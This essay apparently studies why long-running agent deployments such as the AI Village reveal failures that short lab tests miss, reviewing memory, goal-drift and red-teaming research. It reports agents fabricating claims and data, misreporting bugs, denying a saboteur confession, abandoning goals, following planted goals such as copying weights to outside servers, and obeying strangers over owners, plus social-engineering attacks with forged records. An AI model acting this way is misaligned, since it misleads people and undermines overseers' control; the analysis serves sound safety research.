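By then, Gemini could explain away evidence against its belief. It searched the web for a tool to dismantle the firewall, and the search worked, as one would expect if nothing was blocking the network. Gemini concluded instead that the adversary filtered by keyword and that its query had been specific enough to get through.

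### The recovery in June 2026

On 22 June the staff asked all the other agents to help Gemini while staying true to what they themselves thought was logical and real. Some told it directly that the adversary was imaginary. Others tried the language of therapy or suggested a game. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among those pushing for two simple tests, `curl`, a command that fetches a web page, and a simulated software installation. Both worked. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the blocked connections in Gemini's firewall tool were normal firewall behaviour. Gemini then said that the results disproved the blockade and that it was "formally retracting" its theory of a hostile adversary.

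The recovery was short compared with the weeks of decline before it. AI Village reports that the whole recovery took nine minutes, while the timestamps in AI Digest's summary suggest about an hour between the opening message and the retraction. The two figures may cover different intervals.

By the end of the day Gemini's notes contained the full correction, and it was still there a week later. Gemini also accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them, because it kept misclicking and trying obscure solutions to technical problems. It now blamed its failures on bugs instead of an adversary.

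The tests may explain why only half of the belief went away. If someone is blocking the network, a successful `curl` is very unlikely, so one success can outweigh a long list of notes about a blockade. But a successful `curl` is no evidence about whether the buttons on a web page work. To find out, Gemini would have needed a test that distinguishes a broken button from a missed click, such as having another agent click the button.

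The recovery may not have lasted either. The summary of the agent's history in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November 2026, says the retraction "didn't hold for long". It describes how Gemini later panicked twice that all its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread a list. Gemini also reported that a site's search was "completely broken" before conceding that its own method was at fault. According to the summary, some of its trouble with browsers and text input was real, but it blamed the tool before checking.

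If a summary dropped the correction before Gemini relapsed, then Gemini forgot it, and a better memory system might have prevented the relapse. If the correction was still in Gemini's notes, the relapse must have had another cause. The Village keeps its agents' memory entries, so researchers could check whether the correction disappeared, and when.

### What belongs to the notes and what to the model

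The June intervention changed the text Gemini received and then its notes, but not the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. Afterwards Gemini stopped believing in an adversary, at least for a while, but kept misclicking. This is fairly good evidence that the belief and the misclicks have different sources, and that the belief depended on something text could alter. A short episode with blank notes might therefore reproduce the misclicks on the first afternoon but never produce a manifesto.

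The division is not exact. The scaffold also stayed the same in June, so the misclicks may come partly from the way it passes screenshots and coordinates between the model and the computer. The belief may also come partly from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have a lasting tendency to explain failure as persecution, which friendly advice and a successful test suppressed for a time.

Some evidence supports this. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model with separate notes, also came to see the Village as an adversary. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that after it asked for a human to reproduce its bugs and nobody could, it recorded that it had debunked them itself and left out that Binksmith had already told the agents the bugs weren't real. But the two agents shared a group chat, and the newer one may have picked up the adversarial view from the older one. Tekofsky also describes Gemini 3 Pro more mildly,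 as an agent that persists through setbacks without expressing distress.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) provides evidence from outside the Village. When its researchers asked a Gemini model about its past, it told a story of strict parents, intrusive thoughts about error and fear of replacement, although no prompt had described it as traumatised or anxious. A question about one's past invites a story, and telling a sad one is very different from fighting with a computer for weeks, but the result suggests that the model can produce this kind of material without any notes of past failures.

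The tone of Gemini's notes also persisted after their contents changed. By November 2026, the opening of its memory no longer mentioned an adversary, but it described four failed code submissions as a "crucible of public failure" that marked the true beginning of its engineering career. The model may write this way about any subject, or it may have copied the style of each summary into the next.

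*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* proposes despair as a different cause. It argues that Village agents generally do not resort to desperate strategies when they face impossible goals, but that Gemini 2.5 Pro struggles with easy tasks as well as hard ones and seems to find being a persistent agent impossible in itself. According to the post, a deeper analysis concluded that this despair pushed the model into misalignment. This analysis is presumably a guest post that AI Digest published shortly before, whose title presents Gemini's time in the Village as a case of "Compounding Misalignment".

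If despair is the cause, Gemini's notes may do harm because they record repeated failure, even if every entry is accurate. Correcting the false claims would then not be enough, and the agent would need either some successes or a shorter record of its failures. The Village's history does not show whether this explanation or the one based on false claims is right, because the claims and the failures accumulated in the same notes. The June intervention does not help much either, since it gave Gemini a corrected belief, a successful installation and much encouragement on the same afternoon.

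The notes also may not fully reflect what Gemini concluded at the time. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that its displayed reasoning often attributed problems to simple misclicks, while its chat messages and memories kept reporting bugs. They suspect that a separate, smaller model rewrites the reasoning before anyone sees it. If so, the discrepancy may come from that model rather than Gemini.

Running fresh instances would settle these questions better than reading more of the logs. Researchers could start new copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same scaffold, some with blank notes and others with the original's notes from mid-June 2026, and do the same with a model that clicks accurately. If both models began to mention an adversary only when they had the old notes, the notes would be the cause. If the blank copies of Gemini also began to mention one, the model's own tendencies would be enough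 to start the process, and the notes might only speed it up. The blank copies would need to run for weeks to be a fair comparison, because on the first day they would have few logged failures from which to form such an expectation.

### A planted goal that travels through memory

The closest laboratory counterpart isolates the last part of the process, in which an agent acts on notes from an earlier session. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) run sessions in pairs. In the first, a planted system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task) gives the agent a harmful or unwanted goal. The agent lacks the tool, permission or occasion to pursue the goal, but it can write to its persistent memory. The second session starts a new agent with neutral instructions and an unrelated task. This agent is able to pursue the goal, and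 only the memory carries over from the first session. A run counts only if the first agent writes the goal down and the second carries it out.

In one scenario, an agent considers a folder of team documents a security risk but has no permission to delete anything, so it leaves a note in memory. A second agent, whose task is to save some code changes, reads the note, finds the folder and deletes the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

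The team tested 11 models on 20 such scenarios, using two kinds of planted prompt. One states the goal outright and may include an instruction to carry it into later sessions. The other describes only the agent's values and beliefs, with no instruction to act or to write anything down. The pooled figures exclude Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios.

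| Share of runs in which the second agent took the unwanted action | Goal stated | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models pooled | 58% | 18% |
| Lowest model | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
| Highest model | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Clearly harmful scenarios | 48% | 14% |
| Scenarios undesirable only in context | 68% | 22% |

When the first agent had a neutral prompt and could write any notes it liked, the second agent never took the unwanted action. The study therefore shows that a bad goal can pass between agents through memory, but gives no evidence that agents develop such goals on their own. The percentages also don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because an automated search first looked for the prompt that worked best for each model and scenario, and the team then ran that prompt eight times. Das and colleagues claim only that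 the behaviour exists. In the formula for field rates, they measure the chance of a bad action given a bad note, but not how often field agents have such notes.

They also placed bad notes directly into the second agent's memory. For most models, these notes led to the unwanted action about as often as notes the first agent had written itself. A planted note therefore seems to be a fair substitute for a self-written one over a single step.

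Which model wrote the note can still matter when the two sessions use different models. In a scenario about copying its own weights to an outside server, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the sequence in 1 of 8 runs when it had to write its own note, and in 5 of 8 when it inherited one from the weaker GPT-5 Mini. Operators who replace a model partway through a field run but keep the old model's notes could therefore see the new model take actions it would seldom have started by itself.

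Das and colleagues tested whether a goal fades by putting up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two. The memory grew substantially in eight of the ten combinations of model and scenario, and in five of those eight, the rate of unwanted action stayed near its maximum to the end. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 acted on the old goal almost every time, even after about 58 kilobytes of newer notes had accumulated.

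The other three faded, all in very harmful scenarios. In one, the agent added a warning in the eleventh session that the entry was a malicious attempt to persist. In another, the agent checked the instruction against its surroundings in the first intervening session and flagged it as suspect. In the third, the agent never rejected the goal, but it had less and less effect as other notes piled up.

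The first two cases resemble Gemini's recovery, except that no other agent had to step in. The difference may be how suspicious the note looks. An order to copy a model to an unknown server immediately looks wrong, while "the interface is buggy" looks like useful experience. A further test by Das and colleagues supports this. They had Claude Opus 4.8 screen every note before it entered memory. Screening reduced the unwanted action from 48% to 14% of runs in the clearly harmful scenarios, but only from 68% to 40% in the others, where a note can pass for an ordinary policy or lesson.

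Even without the memory tool, the second agent sometimes acted on the first agent's goal. The first agent wrote its goal to a file in 74% of sessions, and the second acted on it in 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations of model and scenario when memory was available. The main obstacle was that the second agent had to come across the file and open it. An experimenter who clears an agent's notes but leaves its files in place may therefore remove much of its history but not all of it.

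### Memory that grows

In these experiments the agent wrote the decisive note itself, but within one session and to serve a goal that researchers had planted. The surrounding notes grew over as many as 100 sessions, but those sessions could only add entries, so the original note stayed intact. Village agents, by contrast, have to shorten their notes. The 100-session test therefore shows that an agent will keep following an old note in later sessions, but does not show how repeated shortening turns an honest, uncertain note into a false one.

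*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2026), by Shao, Ren and colleagues, comes closer to that because it studies self-evolving agents, which change through their own accumulated experience and so build their memory instead of being given it. Das and colleagues cite it among studies showing that an agent's safety can degrade when it condenses its memories and loses information. They also cite Liu's *Memory Contagion* (2026), in which a bias from one session reached later agents through a shared memory even when consolidation lost nothing. Memory can therefore mislead an agent when evidence is lost, and also when a complete record contains bad judgements.

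Evidence for goals that nobody planted comes mostly from incidents. Das and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI that its models wrote unauthorised instructions, including some to conceal mistakes, into the summaries that replace an agent's history when it grows too long. The UK's AI Security Institute described unwanted goals that persisted through such summaries during a cybersecurity test. These cases show that the first step can occur without a planted prompt, but not how often it does.

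Accumulated memories that were correct when the agent recorded them can also become false when the world changes. *GLOVE* (2026) studies this problem in web navigation, planning, continuous control and robot navigation, using agents whose memory consists of their past experience. It proposes a module that looks for conflicts between retrieved memories and fresh results, probes the environment to find out what is now true, and replaces outdated entries. The module helped agents adapt after a change, and most of the extra probing occurred around the time of the change.

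Running `curl` did much the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an agent using this kind of method has to recognise a conflict before it can resolve it, and Gemini had taken its own successful web search as a sign that it was outwitting the adversary. Some notes are also harder to check than a network connection. The Village's agents would have had to reread the original email or ask Heifer International to discover that the charity had never used their benefits checker.

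## Rare events and slow drift over long running times

A behaviour may appear in a long run but not in a short one for two reasons. The long run may contain more hours in which something rare can happen, and a laboratory can make up those hours with many short episodes. Or the agent may have become more likely to show the behaviour, because by the tenth week its notes, files and recent history differ from those it started with. Short episodes that all begin from a blank state don't reproduce this change, because the agent never builds up that history.

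### Constant and rising hazards

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, the hazard λ is the chance of the event per hour, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is constant, the chance of at least one event in *T* hours is

$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.002 per hour of making a false claim to a stranger. Over 200 hours, the expected number of such claims is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is about 33%. At three hours per weekday, the AI Village's schedule in late summer 2025, 200 hours take about 13 weeks. A hundred two-hour episodes also total 200 hours and give the same chance of at least one false claim.

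Now suppose that the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to running time, so that λ(*t*) = *kt* with *k* = 0.00002. The chance of at least one event becomes

$$P = 1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T kt\,dt\right) = 1-e^{-kT^2/2}$$

For the 200-hour run, *kT*²/2 is 0.4, which gives a 33% chance of the event, as before. For a two-hour episode it is 0.00004, so a hundred such episodes together have a 0.4% chance of containing the event.

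| Division of the 200 hours | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 200 hours | 33% | 33% |
| 2 runs of 100 hours | 33% | 18% |
| 10 runs of 20 hours | 33% | 4% |
| 100 episodes of 2 hours | 33% | 0.4% |

Short parallel episodes can therefore replace one long run only if the hazard stays constant over time. With the rising hazard, a laboratory would need 10,000 two-hour episodes to have a 33% chance of seeing the event at least once, which is a hundred times the running time of the single long run.

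In principle, researchers could study the end of a long run without repeating all of it. Because the model does not change during a run, time can affect the agent only through what it reads and through the state of its files, accounts and surroundings. If researchers could restore all of that as it was at hour 198, a two-hour episode would cover the last two hours of the run. In the example, a hundred such episodes would have a 55% chance of containing the event. This method, called a seeded history, works only if the restored material includes whatever made the hazard rise.

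### Telling the two apart in field logs

When a behaviour can recur, the simplest check is to compare how often it occurs early and late in a run. On average, half of the events fall in the second half of the run under a constant hazard, and three quarters do under the rising hazard above. Ten events may be too few to detect this difference. Eight or more of the ten fall in the second half about 5% of the time under the constant hazard and 53% under the rising one, so a researcher who used eight as the threshold would miss the rise almost half the time. Field events also come in clusters. One false note can lead to dozens of misleading letters, which count as closer to one event than to dozens.

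For behaviours where only the first occurrence matters, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a template. It records the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the episode. Agents that reach step 20 without one count as censored, which means that their time to a claim is longer than 20 steps by an unknown amount. The paper then fits a logistic regression to every step of every agent:

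$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{T}\beta$$

Here *h* is agent *i*'s hazard at step *t*, *X* describes its model and experimental condition, and α is a separate baseline for each step. If α increases over successive steps, the hazard rises with time even after accounting for differences between models and conditions. Researchers could fit the same equation to a field log using weeks instead of steps.

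Researchers estimating the hazard would first have to decide whether to measure time from the start of each session, the start of each goal or the agent's first day in the Village. A tendency that builds up in the context window should drop when a new session starts, while one that builds up in the notes should continue across sessions and perhaps across goals. Plotting the hazard against all three measures of time could help show where the change is stored.

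Pooling runs can also make the hazard appear to fall over time when it is constant in every run. Suppose half of all runs have a 10% chance of the event each hour and the other half have a 1% chance. In the first hour, the average is 5.5%. After 20 hours, most of the high-risk runs have had the event, and the average among the runs that have not is about 2.2%.

This problem is central to a dispute over data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard per human minute fits the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline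 as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord replaced this hypothesis with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls. The agents' values clustered around 0.6, which indicates a falling hazard.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because tasks of different difficulty, each with its own constant hazard, can produce exactly the same curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper. Zhao proposes running each task more than once. If the hazard within each task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on a single run of a two-hour task, whatever the mix of difficulties. For a hazard with shape *c*, the matching length is 2 to the power 1/*c* hours,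 or about 1.4 hours for the linearly rising hazard above, whose shape is 2. Comparing the rates of single and double success therefore reveals the shape, provided that repeated runs are independent and the mix of difficulties does not change with task length.

On METR's data, Zhao found no model whose hazard demonstrably falls. In the older of two data releases, the estimates for the five most capable models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the estimates suggested a rise for nine of ten models, but for none when Zhao left out tasks whose human times were only estimates. Even a clear rise could mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time, with no change in the agent as it works. Zhao concludes that the question needs experiments with the same task at several lengths. Field behaviours need the same kind of experiment, and a laboratory that wants to know whether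 shorter episodes can replace a 200-hour run should first try its scenario at two, 20 and perhaps 60 hours.

A hazard can also appear to rise only because events are recorded late. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs and mark where each error entered. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between error and visible failure was 67% of the run. In one log, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

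Annotators were asked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favours early answers, and many runs were very short. The largest group, with 59 runs, had a median length of nine steps. Still, if a log records only when damage became visible, early faults will look like late ones. The Vending-Bench breakdowns that started with a misread delivery date could mislead a researcher in the same way. A short episode may contain the original fault but end before any damage is visible, so researchers should score the fault as well as the damage.

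### Goal drift in a stock-trading simulation

Drift is the most obvious reason to expect a rising hazard. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Technical Report* using a simulated hedge fund. The agent manages the fund's portfolio, and its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Clean stocks grow much more slowly than dirty ones, so the agent cannot do both. Each step represents a quarter in which it can buy and sell stocks.

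The pressure to abandon the goal comes from emails and news articles, none of which contain an explicit instruction to change it. A pension fund might complain that the environmental mandate is costing retirees money, or an article might praise a competitor that dropped its own mandate. Colleagues also send unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts yielding to the pressure, it reads articles that approve of its new direction.

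The researchers score drift by taking the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without pressure and subtracting the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the prompt merely stated the goal, scores after 30 steps of pressure ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal. Adding a few sentences to stress that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

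Some of this behaviour may not be goal drift. An employee who is told to maximise a fund's profits, then hears from its stakeholders that the fund is poisoning groundwater, might reasonably conclude that the instructions were incomplete. The scores under the stronger prompt are therefore the better measure of an agent losing its goal.

Agents found it harder to change course in another version, where they had to pursue profits until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens, and agents got worse at switching as it grew longer. GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned purchase in 240 runs, although it failed to sell some of its old stocks in the hardest conditions. The other models also did worse at selling what they already held than at choosing what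 to buy.

Arike and colleagues then tested why a longer first phase causes more drift. When they replaced that phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies the history contained, the more often the agent failed to trade properly afterwards, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

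If copying is the main cause, a longer run matters only because it fills the context window with more examples to copy. The result is therefore hard to apply to the AI Village, where the scaffold regularly clears the window and the agent continues from its notes. Clearing removes the examples, so drift from copying should weaken with each new session unless the notes preserve the habit. The false beliefs that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept in its notes survived many such sessions. An agent could therefore pass a test for drift from copying and still be prone to drift from false beliefs in its notes.

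### Drift inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models with an even more explicit prompt. Over 30 steps (roughly 42,000 tokens at the rate implied by the earlier study), GPT-4o mini still drifted but the newer models showed practically no drift, which on its own suggested that the problem was solved.

The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, presented it as their own, and let them continue for ten steps. Several continued the drift. The table shows this result and three related tests in the trading simulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear twice because the researchers tested each with and without a reasoning phase before it answers.

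| History in the context window | Kept to the goal or recovered it | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| None at the start; 30 steps of pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| 30 steps in which GPT-4o mini drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash; reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude to a lesser extent |
| A change of goal after 32 steps, handled by GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.1 | Most others, mainly by not selling old stocks |
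| The model's own 15 steps under the opposite goal | GPT models, Gemini, Claude with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude without reasoning |

In many of these cases the agent identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. It put new money into profitable stocks and kept the environmental ones it had inherited, even though the prompt told it to use the whole budget. A researcher who only asked the agent to state its goal could miss this failure.

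The team built a second environment, an emergency room where the agent must place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and deaths push it to treat the sickest first. Most of the models kept to this goal, even though many people would find it repugnant. After inheriting a drifting run, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than rearranging a portfolio, though the models' own values or the length of the runs may also play a part.

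These experiments partly support the use of seeded histories, since ten steps with a bad history revealed a weakness that 30 steps of ordinary pressure had not. They do not show how often the newer models would produce such a history themselves, though the first row of the table suggests that this would be rare in this setting. A drifting history from a weaker model is realistic when an operator upgrades the model mid-run or when agents of different quality share records, but it is a poor substitute for the history of a single model that has worked alone for months.

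The test with the model's own history comes closer, but that history showed the agent following an earlier prompt for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the prompt without telling the agent. To study slow drift, they could instead save an agent's notes and recent history every few weeks during a field run and start fresh copies of the same model from each saved state. If copies started from later states abandon the goal more often, the hazard is rising because of something in the saved notes or history.

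### Agents that left their goals in the AI Village

The clearest cases of goal abandonment in the AI Village involve OpenAI models. Tekofsky reports that o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned goals for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets. AI Digest's timeline, whose summaries a language model wrote, describes two cases involving o3. In the summer of 2025, while the agents were designing and taking their own benchmark, o3 spent days trying to scroll through a spreadsheet's version history. In August, when the goal was to complete as many games as possible, it spent the whole week searching its browser history for a spreadsheet.

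That week had only 15 hours of running time, which a laboratory could reproduce overnight. Tekofsky also estimates that agents in early 2025 often got stuck or distracted within minutes to hours. A short episode could therefore, in principle, have caught the behaviour, but it would have been less likely to show how long the behaviour lasts. An episode that starts with a blank history also has no lost spreadsheet to look for.

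The two agents' histories also make slow drift a doubtful explanation. By August, o3 had been in the Village for four months, but GPT-5 joined only on 18 August, with no memory of earlier goals. If GPT-5 soon developed the same habit, months of accumulated notes cannot be necessary to produce it. The models may share a tendency from their training, or GPT-5 may have picked up the habit from o3 in the group chat.

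Sometimes the whole group strayed from its goal. During a week of debates in September 2025, the agents stopped debating to document supposed bugs, even though a staff member repeatedly told them to return. According to the timeline, 48% of the bugs they reported could not be reproduced. A laboratory episode with one agent would have no group to sustain such a project.

Tekofsky writes that by the end of 2025 the newest models stayed on task and that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of abandoning goals. But GPT-5.2 joined the Village after mid-November, so it had been there for at most seven weeks by the end of the year. Its record is censored, in the survival analysis sense, because we can't tell whether GPT-5.2 lacks the tendency or had not had time to show it.

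The goals also mattered. In November the agents had to start a Substack newsletter and join the blogosphere. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, written while this goal was under way, finds that they completed the first part but pursued the second less consistently. Tekofsky similarly observes that late 2025 models often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. They may have slowed more because they ran out of clear next steps than because of the time that had passed. A short episode could test this by starting after the obvious work is finished.

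In 2026, the distraction took a new form. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on, rather than getting stuck in loops as GPT-4.1 had. She compares this to refreshing a mailbox so that nobody assigns you new work. An evaluation designed only to detect o3's spreadsheets would have missed this behavior.

### Whether drift shrinks or only comes later

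A more capable model could have a lower hazard at every point in a run and still drift eventually. If its hazard rises a hundred times more slowly than in the first example, the chance of the event in 200 hours is 0.4%. But the total hazard grows with the square of time, so the chance is back at 33% after 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks at the Village's current schedule of eight hours per weekday. If the hazard were constant, the same hundredfold improvement would last for 20,000 hours, so progress in short tests adds less running time when the hazard rises.

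The trading experiments are consistent with this possibility. Menon and colleagues found that most of the newer models drifted more when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16. These models' near-zero scores under plain pressure may mean that 30 steps were too few for drift to appear. None of the trading runs lasted much more than 50 steps, so the results cannot show what happens over hundreds.

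Capability also does not protect agents from drift in every setting. In Arike and colleagues' test with profit as the goal and the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the smaller Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The larger models may have paid more attention to the stakeholders' objections. Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 switch goals in the trading simulation, but in the emergency room setting, the version with reasoning was one of only two newer models that did not resist ordinary pressure well.

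Some developers still treat drift as a problem, even with better models. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) describes it as a failure that occurs as tasks get longer, and presents a separate agent trained to steer the others back to their goal. This is a reason to keep testing for drift, but it doesn't show how often current models drift.

Good notes may also help limit drift. GPT-5.5's memory, published by AI Digest (2026), lists the Village's current goal and start date, the agents in charge, and GPT-5.5's own assignment, which is to monitor the project's code and public data and take on other parts only if asked. Every new session therefore begins with a reminder of the goal. Such a reminder may have been missing from o3's notes, or present but ineffective. The entry dates from nine days into the project, which is too early to tell whether the reminder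 prevents drift or only delays it. Weeks-long simulations such as Emergence World could test this by running the same model for longer, with and without such a reminder in its notes.

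## Counterparties with their own motives

A reminder of the goal in an agent's notes affects only that agent. The people and other agents it deals with have their own aims. A customer who wants a discount may ask again a week later in a different way, and a charity worker with a full inbox may want nothing from the agent and delete its email.

Laboratories mostly replace real counterparties with either a script or a language model playing a role. A script returns prepared text when the agent does something the researchers anticipated. It is easy to repeat, but it cannot follow up on a weakness that appears only in the agent's third reply, because the scriptwriter did not know about it. Researchers give a role-playing model an identity and a goal, and it improvises responses to whatever the agent says. But it normally begins each episode with no memory of the agent, answers every message and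 stops pursuing its goal when the episode ends. Unless the researchers build in other options, it is also limited to the channel it has, so it cannot share information about the agent with another customer or return under a different name.

### Letters to strangers

In late 2025 the AI Village's Claude agents promoted their benefits checker and a web game by email. Tekofsky reports that they tried to send about 300 messages, most containing fabricated claims about partnerships with charities or adoption of the game. Only dozens got through, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist.

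Nobody asked the agents to make these claims, and most of the letters had no reader, so the basic behaviour needs no counterparty. A laboratory could look for it by giving agents a goal, an outbox and suitable notes. But the claim about Heifer International needed a counterparty to grow as it later did, because the growth began with a form rejection vague enough for the agents to read as encouragement. A language model told to play a charity might write something warmer or more explicit, and either would give the agents a different reply to interpret.

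Whether a message does harm also depends on how the recipient reacts. When the Village's goal was to perform acts of kindness over the holidays, the agents sent people unsolicited thank-you emails, and Tekofsky writes that some recipients experienced them as spam. If the recipients had been simulated and had replied with thanks, this problem would not have appeared.

Because real people were involved, the staff told the agents not to send unsolicited messages and, during an earlier goal, stopped them from unintentionally misleading experiment participants about payment and ethics approval. These decisions were sensible, but they make later field runs less informative. If newer agents send fewer false letters under the rule against unsolicited messages, the rule alone may explain the drop. A laboratory can remove the rule without bothering anyone, which is a good reason to accept simulated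 recipients here despite their faults.

### A contact list that did not exist

Other agents can be counterparties too. In the spring of 2025, while the Village's agents were organising a live event, o3 told them about a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. The other agents believed it, and Tekofsky estimates that they lost more than eight hours as a result. The Village ran for two hours a day, so that was at least four days of its time.

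Nothing suggests that o3 meant to deceive anyone. It often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated that data as real. A laboratory episode with o3 alone could catch it inventing data. It would miss the damaging part, which required other agents that tended to agree and had work depending on the list.

There is some laboratory evidence for the agreement. Kozobarich summarises an experiment on the "Mandela effect", in which agents read group discussions where other agents supported a false claim with persuasive evidence. The readers later adopted the claim as a memory. A group of agents that researchers have arranged in advance can therefore be enough to spread a false belief.

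Correcting such a belief is harder to script. In one Village incident, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and when humans told them it did not exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. In the game with hidden saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. It had a reason to deny it, since a saboteur's task was to avoid detection. When Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents began to doubt the evidence, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A prepared message could supply Sonnet's first denial, but not its replies to whatever evidence the others produced next.

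Removing the other agents changes ordinary behaviour as well. During the Village's gaming competition, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the goal without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

### Journalists against a shopkeeper

Customers of Anthropic's shop agent in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom wanted it to fail. The agent bought a PlayStation for "marketing purposes", according to a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, and within days it gave away nearly all its stock. Stern (2025), in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, puts the loss at hundreds of dollars in the headline, while Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, puts it at more than $1,000 after three weeks.

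Stern writes that the journalists dealt with the agent in small groups and "collectively tried to outsmart" it, so a trick that worked for one person was soon available to the rest. In an excerpt in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), the newspaper's director of data journalism accuses the agent of breaking an invented company rule and demands that it stop charging. All prices fell to zero. Another journalist used forged records of a board decision to suspend the powers of Seymour Cash, the CEO agent that supervised the shop agent. Someone writing a test of whether a shop agent gives discounts could easily leave out an attack on its manager.

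It is unclear how much of this depended on persistence. The demand to stop charging might have worked on a fresh copy of the agent on its first morning, and researchers could test this by sending it then. Novelty probably also made the newsroom worse than an ordinary office. Anthropic's own staff took some months to tire of asking for deals, and the newsroom run lasted only three weeks.

Real customers also make requests at the same time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs' chief executive thinks the agent handles a single task well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred parallel requests. A test with one simulated customer per episode removes that load.

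### Two weeks of probing

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to find weaknesses in AI agents. The agents had persistent memory, their own email accounts, access to the chat platform Discord and unrestricted use of the command line on a virtual machine. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, who had configured it and was in charge of it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, many of them trying to make something break.

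Counterparties often got what they wanted just by asking. The two Claude agents ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who was not their owner, even when the request had no clear purpose and did not benefit the owner. They refused mainly when a request looked openly suspicious. Another agent refused to give a stranger a sensitive number from its owner's email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent forwarded it with the number included. After a researcher told two agents to respond to each other, they continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

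The nine-day conversation was a deliberate attempt to reproduce something that had seemed to happen by accident. Two agents had appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange, and an owner had panicked and shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to continue. Anyone who attributed the exchange to a tendency of the agents would have missed that person's role.

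Other failures took sustained effort to produce. One agent had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. A researcher complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. The agent deleted names from its memory, showed what it had removed, and eventually agreed to leave the server and stop responding to people. A second researcher caught it in an apparent contradiction about what it had deleted, which gave the first more to use against it. The agent refused, however, to erase its memory file completely. After promising for more than an hour to leave, it stayed because of a single message from its owner.

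Shapira and colleagues believe this worked because the agent had actually done something wrong. A role-player with an invented grievance might be less successful, since the agent could check its records and find nothing to apologise for. To reproduce the episode, a laboratory would need to give the agent a history that contains the offence and an opponent who can respond to each concession.

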